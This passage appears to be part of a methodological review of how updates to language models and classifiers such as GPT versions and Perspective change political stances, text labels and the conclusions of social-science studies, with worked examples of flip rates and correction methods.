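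The evidence is stronger for post-training, in which a company takes a model that only continues text and trains it to follow instructions and answer in a certain manner. Faulborn and colleagues compared open-weight models from three families before and after this stage. The models were roughly neutral before it and leaned left afterwards, although the scores from before post-training were very uncertain and depended on the wording of the prompt.

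Phan and colleagues deliberately shifted the stance of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by training it on about 1,000 prompts and rewarding balanced and helpful answers. Its score on the scale of American politicians moved from −8.1 to −5.0. A small amount of extra training can therefore shift a model's stance enough to look like substantial drift between two versions. Any claim that OpenAI's training had this effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 is still an inference from other models.

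**Model size** has less support as an explanation for the changes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* found that larger open models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, but Faulborn and colleagues saw little effect of size. If size were decisive, successive flagship models should have moved left, and most comparisons of GPT versions did not find this.

Liu and colleagues also suggested interaction with users as a possible cause of the shift, partly because GPT-3.5 had more users than GPT-4 and shifted more. That comparison covers only two models, and a dated snapshot does not learn from its conversations. User feedback could still influence a later snapshot if the company used it in training.

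A company policy of neutrality is a plausible cause of the refusals and hedging. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT should have no political bias, and that it uses its bias test to find targeted fixes. That makes policy a good explanation for changes in GPT-5 and later models. For 2023 the evidence is only circumstantial. GPT-4 began to decline opinion questions with a standard phrase that looks like something it was trained to write, but OpenAI did not document such a change at the time. The technology industry's embrace of Donald Trump, which Gizmodo mentions as a tempting explanation for the rightward shift, is unlikely to explain Liu and colleagues' results because their snapshots date from 2023, a year before his re-election.

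A company can also carry out such a policy without retraining the model. Anthropic adds instructions on even-handedness to every conversation with Claude Opus 4.7 on its chat website, but not through its API. When Phan and colleagues added those instructions to their API calls, sentiment consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent and helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent. A few paragraphs of text therefore produced changes as large as many of those between GPT versions. A researcher who tested Claude on the website one year and through the API the next could report a political shift even if the model had not changed.

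## How labels for political and sentiment texts change between versions

A change in a model's own political answers matters to a labelling study only if the labels change too. Few studies directly measure how many labels change between versions. Most compare each version with human coders and report which one scores higher. But a new version can match the coders at least as closely as the old one and still change hundreds of labels.

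### Equal accuracy and different labels

Suppose trained coders have labelled 1,000 carbon-tax posts "against" or "other", and an old and a new version of a model each match 850 of these gold labels. Each version mislabels 150 posts. With only two categories, the versions disagree on a post exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so

disagreements = 150 + 150 − 2 × (posts that both versions mislabel)

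| Posts that both versions mislabel | Posts on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| 150 (identical mistakes) | 0 |
| 103 | 94 |
| 22 or 23 (unrelated mistakes) | about 255 |
| 0 (no mistakes in common) | 300 |

The second row uses the average overlap that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found among text-generating models on congressional tweets. Accuracy is 0.85 for both versions in every row.

A new version can be more accurate overall and still mislabel some posts that the old version labelled correctly. Each such error is a negative flip, and each old error that the new version corrects is a positive flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of texts. If the old version labels 850 of 1,000 posts correctly, and the new one corrects 90 of the old mistakes but makes 60 new ones, accuracy rises from 85 to 88 per cent.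 However, 150 labels have changed, and the negative flip rate is 6 per cent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of texts that the old version got right, which gives 60 / 850, or 7.1 per cent. Rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Negative flips are common when developers update open-weight models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports them for updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, at rates reaching more than 60 per cent. Many of them occurred in summarisation, because its scores are continuous and even a slight decline can count as a flip. Updates that improved performance a little caused more negative flips than those that improved it a lot. This makes sense because every negative flip is a mistake by the new version, so a version that is right on 980 of the 1,000 posts can have at most 20.

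If researchers could predict which labels an update will change from correct to incorrect, they could check those labels by hand. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested whether signals available while the model runs could predict these changes, called negative flips, and, as the title indicates, found none that worked universally.

### Changed labels and changed shares

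Many studies report only the share of texts in each category, which can stay the same while individual labels change:

| | New version: "against" | New version: "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: "against" | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Old version: "other" | 60 | 760 | 820 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Both versions label 18 per cent of the posts "against", yet they assign different labels to 120 posts. These differences don't affect the overall share, but they could change findings about which legislators attack the tax or whether hostile posts get more replies.

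A change in the share of texts given a particular label sets a lower limit on the number of labels that changed between versions. If the share labelled "against" falls from 18 to 12 per cent in a set of 1,000 texts, at least 60 labels must have changed. The true number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on tweets, advertisements and manifestos

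Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, labelled the same political texts with GPT-3 and then with GPT-4. Their first task used 945 tweets about the US Supreme Court, posted after either its 2018 ruling for a baker who had refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple or its 2020 rulings on Donald Trump's financial records. The researchers coded the tweets themselves as positive, neutral or negative. Their prompt explained the ruling and gave six worked examples.

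GPT-3 correctly identified whether a tweet was positive or negative 88.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did slightly worse, but both versions did much better than older tools such as a RoBERTa model trained on Twitter sentiment, which was right 64.3 per cent of the time. However, GPT-4 labelled tweets "neutral" much more often than the researchers did.

The probabilities behind the labels also changed. For a tweet that sarcastically congratulated the Court on record-low public confidence, GPT-3 gave "negative" a probability of 77 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 99 per cent. The label stayed the same, but the tweet's sentiment score changed because Ornstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build a continuous score. For more than 70 per cent of the tweets, GPT-4 assigned a probability above 99 per cent to a single label. A researcher who hand-checked every tweet whose label had a probability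 below 90 per cent would check the sarcastic one with GPT-3 but not with GPT-4.

Ornstein and colleagues suggest that post-training is the cause. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 with human feedback to give answers that people like in a chat, and this tuning can distort its next-word probabilities. They advise researchers not to assume the latest model is the best for measurement.

GPT-4 was also little or no better than GPT-3 at rating the tone of 935 political advertisements and at placing British party manifestos on ideological scales. The manifesto comparison does not isolate the effect of the model version, because the prompt and the length of the text also changed. GPT-3 classified 18,263 sentences from 18 manifestos, and the researchers averaged the results for each manifesto. With GPT-4, they used a method developed by Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego, in which the model reads a whole manifesto and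 scores it. Because GPT-3 has been retired, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison with only the model changed.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on congressional bills

In *Multiclass Classification of Policy Documents with Large Language Models*, Gunes and Florczak (2023) provide the most informative comparison of individual labels. They used `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` and `gpt-4-0314` to sort 11,300 titles of US congressional bills into 21 policy topics, such as health or defence, plus a category for private bills. Research assistants had already coded the titles.

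GPT-3.5 was right on 63 per cent of the titles and GPT-4 on 69 per cent. The models gave the same label to 7,291 titles, about 65 per cent, and were right on 83 per cent of those. These figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to the rest:

| Outcome | Titles (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6,050 | 54% |
| Only GPT-4 right (positive flip) | 1,750 | 15% |
| Only GPT-3.5 right (negative flip) | 1,050 | 9% |
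| Both wrong, same label | 1,250 | 11% |
| Both wrong, different labels | 1,200 | 11% |

GPT-4 was six points more accurate than GPT-3.5, but it gave more than a third of the titles a different label. It mislabelled about 15 per cent of the titles that GPT-3.5 had labelled correctly. The cases in the last row could not occur in a two-category task, because two models that both mislabelled a title would give it the same label.

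The improvement was also uneven across topics. GPT-4 did much better on defence and international affairs, but its score for immigration was 0.28, compared with 0.85 for GPT-3.5. A scholar of immigration policy who upgraded because of the higher overall accuracy would have gotten much worse data.

Gunes and Florczak gave the two models different prompts, and comparing versions was not their aim. GPT-3.5 received one title at a time with the full description of every topic. Because GPT-4 was more expensive, it received 100 titles at once with only the topic names, a few examples for two categories and some advice on difficult cases. They told it, for instance, that the codebook places veterans' affairs under defence. GPT-3.5 sometimes returned a "veterans affairs" topic that was not on the list. It gave 638 titles an invalid label or an answer in the wrong format, which accounts for about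 a sixth of the disagreements. Excluding those titles raised its accuracy to 67 per cent.

Changing the prompt can alter many labels even when the model stays the same. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tested seven models with several versions of the same annotation tasks. When GPT-4o mini repeated a task in the same form, its labels hardly varied, with an average Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.94. When the task design changed, the most common label changed for 22 to 27 per cent of the items. That figure covers several designs, so the rate for any two of them is probably lower. Still, the different prompts could account for a considerable part of the 35 per cent disagreement on the bills.

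### GPT-4o and later versions

Counts of changed labels on political texts are hard to find for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so researchers have to rely on less direct comparisons. In *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues compared four OpenAI snapshots on a related task. They gave each model the names of two European parties and asked it to compare their left–right positions. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to turn many such comparisons into a score for each party. They did this for nine election years between 1979 and 2019, using party lists from three datasets.

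| Snapshots compared | Correlation between party scores |
|---|---|
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` | 0.97–0.98 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` | 0.87–0.95 |

The scores from GPT-3.5 resembled those from the full GPT-4o slightly less than those from GPT-4o mini. Much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o was an improvement, since GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with a survey of experts (0.89 to 0.93) than GPT-3.5's did (0.75 to 0.81, depending on the year).

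Two snapshots released about eleven weeks apart gave nearly the same party scores, while moving to a new generation changed them more. The method cannot show whether a newer model places all parties further to the right, because each pairing records only the parties' relative positions. The models also relied on what they had learned about each party in training, so results may be less stable when they label unfamiliar posts.

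In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) had `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` score real tweets from −1 to 1 by how favourable they were to Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Two people scored tweets by ordinary users in the same way, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.783, the highest of the methods tested. Tuning the models on hand-coded tweets improved both, though it may have improved GPT-4o less, so tuning may narrow the gap between versions.

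A high correlation with human scores does not guarantee that two versions agree with each other. If two sets of scores each correlate with the human scores at *r*, the lowest possible correlation between them is

r² − (1 − r²) = 2r² − 1

If a successor to GPT-4o also correlated with the human scores at 0.783, its correlation with GPT-4o could be as low as 0.23. Such a low value is unlikely because models tend to share mistakes, but the correlation with human scores does not rule it out. If both models correlated with the human scores at 0.95, the minimum would be 0.81.

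A regularly updated ranking of models can also miss changes in individual labels between versions. *TextClass Benchmark* (González-Bustamante, 2024) describes a project that repeatedly tests models on social-science labelling tasks and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Each model is matched against every other and wins if its F1 score is more than 0.05 higher. Any smaller difference is a draw. Two versions that each label 85 per cent of texts correctly would therefore normally draw, even if they disagreed on 30 per cent of the texts.

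The first round of González-Bustamante's project covered toxic comments in English, German, Russian and Chinese, with 750 test texts per language. GPT-4o was the only general-purpose OpenAI model among the 24 entries, so the round did not compare OpenAI versions. By the time he published the results, he had added o1-preview and o1-mini for later rounds. Because each model in a round labels the same fixed texts, the project could also publish how many labels change from one version to the next.

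Some evidence suggests that answers can change even between snapshots of GPT-4o. Cen and colleagues, studying the 2024 US election, saw an abrupt and lasting change in its answers on 2 October, when the model name switched from the May snapshot to the August one. Those were answers to survey questions, however, and labels for texts may have changed less.

### Whether a model's politics affect its labels

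A model's political leaning could affect its labels by changing what it treats as neutral. A left-leaning model might label a mild post in favour of a carbon tax "neutral" and an equally mild post against it "right-wing". If a new version leaned less to the left, the labels for both posts could change.

Feng, Park and colleagues showed in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) that further training can change which texts a model mislabels. They trained existing models further on left-wing or right-wing news and social media, which shifted the models' answers on the Political Compass test. They then trained the models to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models had similar overall scores but made different mistakes. Left-leaning models were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models were better at detecting it against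 groups such as white people and men.

The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the political training themselves. But they used small, older models and trained them on deliberately partisan texts, then on labelled examples. Successive versions of GPT differ in many other ways, and their political differences may be too small to have the same effect.

Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on both writing and labelling. For the writing task, they had each model complete a sentence about a woman who has an abortion, 500 times in each language. Human coders then marked each completion as liberal or not:

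| Language | Liberal completions, GPT-3.5 (of 500) | Liberal completions, GPT-4 (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 129 | 448 |
| Swedish | 147 | 213 |
| Polish | 109 | 161 |

For the labelling task, they took 377 English tweets by members of the US Congress about content moderation, all of which dealt with economics or health and safety. They translated the tweets into Swedish and Polish with Google Translate. The models then placed each tweet in one of seven categories from "extreme left" to "extreme right", with "no bias" in the middle. The figures below are the estimated probabilities of a left-leaning label:

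| Tweets | Swedish, GPT-3.5 | Swedish, GPT-4 | Polish, GPT-3.5 | Polish, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.588 | 0.413 |
| Health and safety | 0.830 | 0.737 | 0.635 | 0.367 |
| Both | 0.818 | 0.715 | 0.621 | 0.380 |

GPT-4 wrote more liberal texts about abortion than GPT-3.5 but labeled fewer tweets as left-leaning. Predicting the change in labels from the change in the abortion texts would therefore have given the wrong direction. The two tasks covered different topics, though, and both changes might have gone in the same direction if both tasks had been about abortion.

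Walker and Timoneda describe the Polish labels as significantly more conservative with GPT-4. Their analysis does not establish this, because it groups "no bias" with all the right-wing categories as "not left-leaning". GPT-4 may have answered "no bias" more often, which would fit its tendency to answer "neutral" in the study by Ornstein and colleagues. There are no gold labels for the tweets' political leaning, so either version could be closer to the truth.

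The estimated probabilities may also be too high. In the abortion task, 109 of 500 Polish completions from GPT-3.5 (22 per cent) were liberal, but the statistical model's estimate is 43 per cent. The other abortion estimates overstate the odds by a similar factor, about 2.75. If the labelling estimates have the same problem, the probability of a left-leaning label still fell, but from about 37 to 18 per cent in Polish and from about 62 to 48 per cent in Swedish. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain.

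The gap between the languages also matters for comparative research. The Swedish and Polish tweets were translations of the same originals, yet the estimated gap between them grew from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 34 with GPT-4. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which listed the left-wing categories first in Swedish and the right-wing categories first in Polish.

Walker and Timoneda attribute the differences between languages to the training texts, and the changes between versions to OpenAI's efforts to filter GPT-4's output. The first explanation is plausible, since Swedish answers were more liberal than Polish ones in both tasks and both versions. The second is harder to support because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and training data, and the study cannot separate these causes. Walker and Timoneda also cite Lunardi and colleagues (2024), who found that bias in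 one task does not necessarily imply bias in another.

A more direct test would use two versions whose stances are known to differ and have both label the same posts by left-wing and right-wing authors. With gold labels for every post, a researcher could see whether the new version's mistakes favoured one side more than the old version's did. Without such a test, she should not treat a stable questionnaire score as evidence that her labels are stable, or a changed score as evidence that they are wrong.

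### How updates to Perspective changed published rankings

Researchers had already had this problem with Perspective, a service developed by Jigsaw and Google that scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective is a classifier rather than a chatbot, but researchers also use it through an API and cannot control when it changes. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that its developers communicated updates poorly and appeared to have made some without a formal announcement.

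They rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and use Perspective to measure the toxicity of the model's output. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

| | Scored by September 2020 | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |

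The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 46 per cent, although the texts were the same. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the net fall is nearly as large as the total number of changed labels.

The updates also affected HELM, a public benchmark that ranked 37 language models on toxicity and many other measures. HELM's maintainers had added models at different times and kept the original scores, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' output in April 2023, the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share of toxic output fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. One of Microsoft's models dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6 per cent. The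 top-ranked models moved little.

HELM had been running for only about six months. Many of its models had such similar scores that small changes were enough to reorder them.

Mixing scores from different dates also made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues scored prompts and continuations with the same version of Perspective. Many researchers reused the published 2020 scores for the prompts and ran only the new continuations through Perspective. The 2020 standard was stricter, so many fairly mild prompts counted as toxic, and these prompts tended to produce milder continuations.

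They advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison instead of reusing scores from earlier papers. This was possible for HELM because the benchmark had kept the text each model generated as well as its score.

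## Whether a change of model changes a study's conclusions

The updates to Perspective reordered a public ranking. Most social scientists care more about a coefficient, such as the gap between two parties in hostile posts, and want to know whether a different labeller would have changed it. Several teams have tested this by having language models relabel the texts of published studies and rerunning the analyses. Nearly all of them compared different models rather than successive versions of one model, so their results are only indirect evidence about version drift.

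### Fourteen political science papers

In *Data Annotation with Large Language Models* (2025), Eddie Yang, Zoey Wang, Carl Zhou and Yaosheng Xu re-examined 14 papers published in leading political science journals since 2018. The original researchers had labeled their texts using human coders or trained classifiers. Yang and his co-authors had 15 models, some hosted and some open-weight, label the texts again with a standard prompt. This produced more than 300 million labels, which they used to rerun the original analyses.

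The new estimates departed from the original conclusions in 37 per cent of cases, according to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a page of reading notes on the paper. A case counted if the coefficient's sign or statistical significance changed. Yang (2025), summarising the paper on social media, wrote that the coefficients varied greatly and often altered the original conclusions, but he gave no percentage, so the exact figure comes from the notes.

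The 37 per cent figure includes both much more serious cases and those in which a result only gained or lost statistical significance, which a few changed labels can cause. According to the notes, some estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive with the same texts and prompt, and were significant at both extremes.

A changed conclusion is also not necessarily a wrong one, because the original labels contain errors too. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, another page of the same notes, gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and of 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. These values are low, but human coders often do little better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, which used a different set of 14 studies, divided them by how well three doctoral students agreed:

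| | Students with one another (average alpha) | Models with students (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The figures for the models exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13. A second team of human coders might therefore also have overturned some of the original conclusions. The table cannot show how many, because it compares labels rather than regression results.

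### Wrong conclusions in 2,361 hypothesis tests

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested many more hypotheses. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might test with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They used 18 models and several wordings of each prompt to produce 13 million labels, then ran 1.4 million regressions and compared each result with the one from human labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if, for example, the model's labels showed a significant effect and the human labels did not.

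The smallest models, with about one billion parameters, led to wrong conclusions half the time, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models with 70 billion or more. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Depending on the model's size, the regressions missed between 31 and 59 per cent of the effects present in the human labels. Even when they detected a real effect, their estimate of its size was often wrong.

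Labels assigned by coin toss would show no significant effect about 95 per cent of the time, so they would be right about most hypotheses without a true effect and wrong about most of the others. If the two kinds were equally common, coin tosses would give the wrong conclusion about half the time, as the smallest models did, so those models may have been almost useless. When Baumann and colleagues used only 1,000 of the human labels and no model, they still reached a wrong conclusion about 20 per cent of the time, because a smaller sample gives less precise estimates. The largest models' 31 per cent looks better by this comparison, and part of it may similarly come from borderline results that almost any change in the data would reverse.

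They also tested how far a dishonest researcher could distort the results by choosing among the models and prompts. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses without a true effect, at least one combination produced a false positive. A high rate is expected with this many combinations. If 18 models with two prompts each gave 36 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, at least one would be significant 84 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that, for 68.3 per cent of the true effects, some combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. An author who tries several snapshots and reports only one can select results in the same way, and readers of the paper would have almost no way to detect it.

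### A literacy programme, Russian news and exposure to AI

Overall error rates do not show what happens to a particular finding. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) used eight open-weight models to relabel the texts from two published studies. (Eddie Yang's co-author, Dashun Wang, did not work on the study of 14 papers.) They ran the models on their own hardware at a temperature of zero, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

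The first study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Human graders scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the programme raised the scores for essays on social studies by an effect size of 0.44. When eight models scored the essays, the effect ranged from 0.19 (Olmo-3-7B) to 0.35 (Gemma-3-27B). All eight estimates were positive and significant, but the largest was 84 per cent higher than the smallest. All were below the human figure, so averaging them would not have reproduced it.

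The model whose scores agreed best with the graders' scores did not give the effect estimate closest to theirs. Scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated with the human scores at 0.73, and those from Gemma at 0.65. If the models' errors were unrelated to the programme, a standardised effect would shrink in proportion to this correlation, to about 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.29 for Gemma. But Gemma gave the larger effect, which suggests that at least one of the models scored the essays of pupils in the programme differently from those of other pupils.

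The second study found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad, by about 0.24 on a probability scale. Some of the models reproduced this, including both sizes of gpt-oss. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite result, with officials more likely to appear in connection with bad news. Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items. Deciding whether a report implicitly credits an official is harder than scoring an essay against a detailed rubric, which may be why this finding was less robust.

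Economists face the same problem when they use a model's labels as a predictor. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models rate how exposed the tasks in various occupations are to AI, using the rubric that most such research follows. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. They then used the scores to compare changes over time between more and less exposed workers. In data on individuals, the size of the coefficient varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on the model. In county-level data, the estimate was significantly negative with one model and positive but insignificant with another.

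Some of the 2.4-fold variation could come from differences in scale. If one model scored every task 2.4 times as high as another did, its coefficient per point of exposure would be 2.4 times smaller, but the two sets of scores would contain the same information. Dividing each set by its own standard deviation would remove this difference. It would not help with the county-level result, because rescaling cannot change a coefficient's sign.

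### Incivility, political threats and attack advertisements

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera reran one regression on each of three hand-coded datasets and changed only the source of the labels. They took labels from five text-generating models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral), each with and without worked examples in the prompt, and from RoBERTa, which they had trained on the hand-coded texts.

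| Estimate | Text-generating models, compared with gold labels | RoBERTa, compared with gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in incivility between Republicans' and Democrats' tweets | Wrong sign in all ten set-ups, significant in eight | Nearly identical |
| Change over the years in the share of articles conveying a political threat | Same sign; GPT-5.5 with examples nearly identical, Llama and Mistral too high, GPT-5.5-mini with examples too low | Slightly too high |
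| Difference between incumbents and other candidates in the use of negative advertisements | Same sign; the best models nearly identical, others too high | Nearly identical |

The human coders' labels showed Republican members of Congress being uncivil less often than Democrats, but the labels from all five text-generating models showed the opposite. A researcher who had tested her finding with all five would have wrongly called it robust. She might have discovered the problem by also running RoBERTa, but she would have needed hand-coded tweets to train it.

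The prompt also made a large difference on these tweets. GPT-5.5-mini was the worst of the ten set-ups without examples in the prompt and the best with them. But Yang reports that adding examples improved reliability only marginally across the 14 political science papers, and Baumann and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in risk that their analysis explained. The choice of prompt can therefore matter a great deal in a particular study even if it makes little difference on average.

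### How well corrections performed

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera then applied design-based supervised learning, which uses a random hand-coded sample to correct the estimates. The correction brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the one from gold labels. These included the estimates from GPT-5.5-mini without examples, which had mislabelled 48 per cent of the tweets, and from Mistral with examples, which had put the party gap 23 percentage points too high.

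The correction was much less impressive in its precision. These are the average margins of error for the party gap when the researcher hand-codes a tenth of the tweets:

| Labels used | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Worst of the ten set-ups, corrected | ±23 points |
| Best of the ten set-ups, corrected | ±15 points |
| Hand-coded tenth only, no model | ±12.5 points |
| Three open-weight models combined, corrected | about ±12 points |
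| Gold labels for all tweets | ±4 points |

The researcher would have done better using only her own labels than adding those of any single text-generating model. Adding labels from three models combined did about as well as using hers alone. On this task, the correction protected her from getting the wrong sign but did not reduce the number of texts she had to read and label herself.

Whether a model helps depends on how many errors it makes relative to how much the outcome varies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera require the average squared error of their trained classifier to be smaller than the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. For a yes-or-no label and a simple party comparison, the average squared error is the share of texts that the model mislabels, and the variance is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of texts in the category. If 30 per cent of carbon-tax posts are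 hostile, the model helps only if it mislabels less than about 21 per cent of the posts. The limit falls to about 9 per cent if only 10 per cent are hostile. Researchers can check this on the hand-coded sample before they pay for the rest of the labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of combining human labels with model labels. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method, confidence-driven inference, brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no model, false positives occurred about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Baumann and colleagues conclude that 100 human labels guard against false positives better than 100,000 from a model.

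This is true, but a test can produce few false findings simply because it rarely detects any difference. Suppose 35 per cent of party A's posts and 25 per cent of party B's are hostile. With 50 hand-coded posts from each party, a researcher would detect the gap only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent with 500 from each. This fits Yang's estimate that a correction needs 600 to 1,000 or more gold labels before it is worth the loss of precision.

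*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference, another method that uses a hand-coded sample to adjust the estimate. Design-based supervised learning removed more bias on average, but its performance varied more from case to case. A researcher with only one dataset may reasonably prefer prediction-powered inference because it is more consistent.

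### Findings that held

Some studies reached the same conclusions with a different labeller. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, relabelled the messages participants sent one another in three published experiments. They used three language models, ran each five times and took the most common label. They also hired three research assistants to recode all the messages, which shows how much a change of human coders would matter. Most of the other re-analyses lack this comparison.

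The models' labels agreed with the new human labels at a kappa of 0.75, while the new and original human labels agreed at only 0.68. The main conclusions of all three papers held. One of these was that two players are more likely to reach the efficient outcome when one has promised something to the other. This effect had a z-statistic of 3.61 with the assistants' labels and 4.68 with the models'. (A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.)

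Some secondary results did not replicate at first. Participants had invented shorthand for ideas that came up often, which the assistants understood but the models misread. All the original results replicated once Baranski and colleagues explained the shorthand in the prompt. The study is encouraging, but it tested three models in combination, so it does not show that each would have been good enough alone. Baranski had also co-written one of the three original papers, and an outsider might have found it harder to spot the shorthand.

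An informal replication by the economist Scott Cunningham shows that a finding can hold even when many of the labels change. According to a summary of Cunningham in *Claude Code 15*, he used GPT-4o mini to relabel 304,995 segments of US congressional speeches about immigration. The original study had used a trained RoBERTa classifier to label them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The two sets of labels matched for only 69 per cent of the segments, but both showed Democrats and Republicans moving sharply apart since the 1970s.

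This is because only about 4 per cent of the labels switched between favourable and unfavourable. Most of the other disagreements involved the neutral category, because GPT-4o mini labelled uncertain cases "neutral". If a labeller does this equally often for both parties' speeches, the measured distance between the parties shrinks but the direction of the trend stays the same.

### Which estimates survive a change of labeller

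A researcher can use linear regression to measure how changed labels affect an estimate. Suppose she has labels from an old and a new model for the same posts. She subtracts the old label from the new one for each post, which gives +1, 0 or −1, and regresses these differences on party. The coefficient is exactly the amount by which the party gap changes when she replaces the old labels with the new ones.

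In the carbon-tax study, which has 1,000 posts from each party, the new model might change 200 of the 2,000 labels. If the changes go towards "against" and "other" equally often and are unrelated to party, the gap will move by less than 2.8 percentage points in 95 per cent of cases. If every change in party A's posts is towards "against" and every change in party B's is towards "other", the gap will move by 20 points. The number of changed labels limits how far the gap can move, but the actual movement depends on whether the changes favour one side of the comparison.

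Findings of large effects hold more often after a change of model than findings of small ones. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion was lower for larger effects and approached 70 per cent when the p-value was near 0.05.

Changing the model alters the size of an effect more often than its direction. The literacy programme had a positive estimated effect under all eight models, but the size of the estimate varied widely. A meta-analysis or cost–benefit calculation that uses the size of an effect therefore needs more safeguards against model changes than a test of whether there is an effect.

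Categories that the text states openly are safer than those that a reader must infer. The notes on the 14 political science papers report high agreement where the evidence was explicit and low agreement where the labeller had to draw an inference. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, the risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour, but exceeded 65 per cent for classifying ideology and framing with some models. They found no relationship between this risk and how well human coders agreed with one another, so researchers still need to check the model even when their coders agree closely.

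Averages and shares are fragile because they depend directly on how readily a labeller assigns a category. In a comparison between groups, any part of this effect that is the same for both groups cancels out. The three models that rated exposure to AI differed by a factor of 3.6 in their averages, but by less in the individual-level coefficients.

These patterns are only tendencies, and relying on them would not have prevented the problem in the study of congressional incivility. The party gap was a comparison between groups, but the models' errors depended on party. Only labels from the human coders, or from a classifier trained on those labels, revealed the problem.

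### From different models to successive versions

Few of these re-analyses include two models from the same family. Both sizes of gpt-oss reproduced the result on Russian news, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-mini both got the sign of the incivility gap wrong. This is weak evidence that related models lead to the same conclusions, because the unrelated models got the incivility gap wrong too. The pairs also differ in size rather than in version, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a company replaces one snapshot with the next.

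The version comparisons in earlier sections suggest that switching snapshots within a generation usually preserves relative positions. Party positions stayed nearly the same between two GPT-3.5 snapshots, and Benoit and colleagues found little change on five of six issues with newer snapshots of GPT-4o and Claude. Switching generations may matter more. The gap that Walker and Timoneda measured between Swedish and Polish labels grew by about 70 per cent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but kept its direction, a pattern similar to the spread between unrelated models in the literacy study. These comparisons are too few to support a general rule, and none measures how often a significant result disappears or changes sign.

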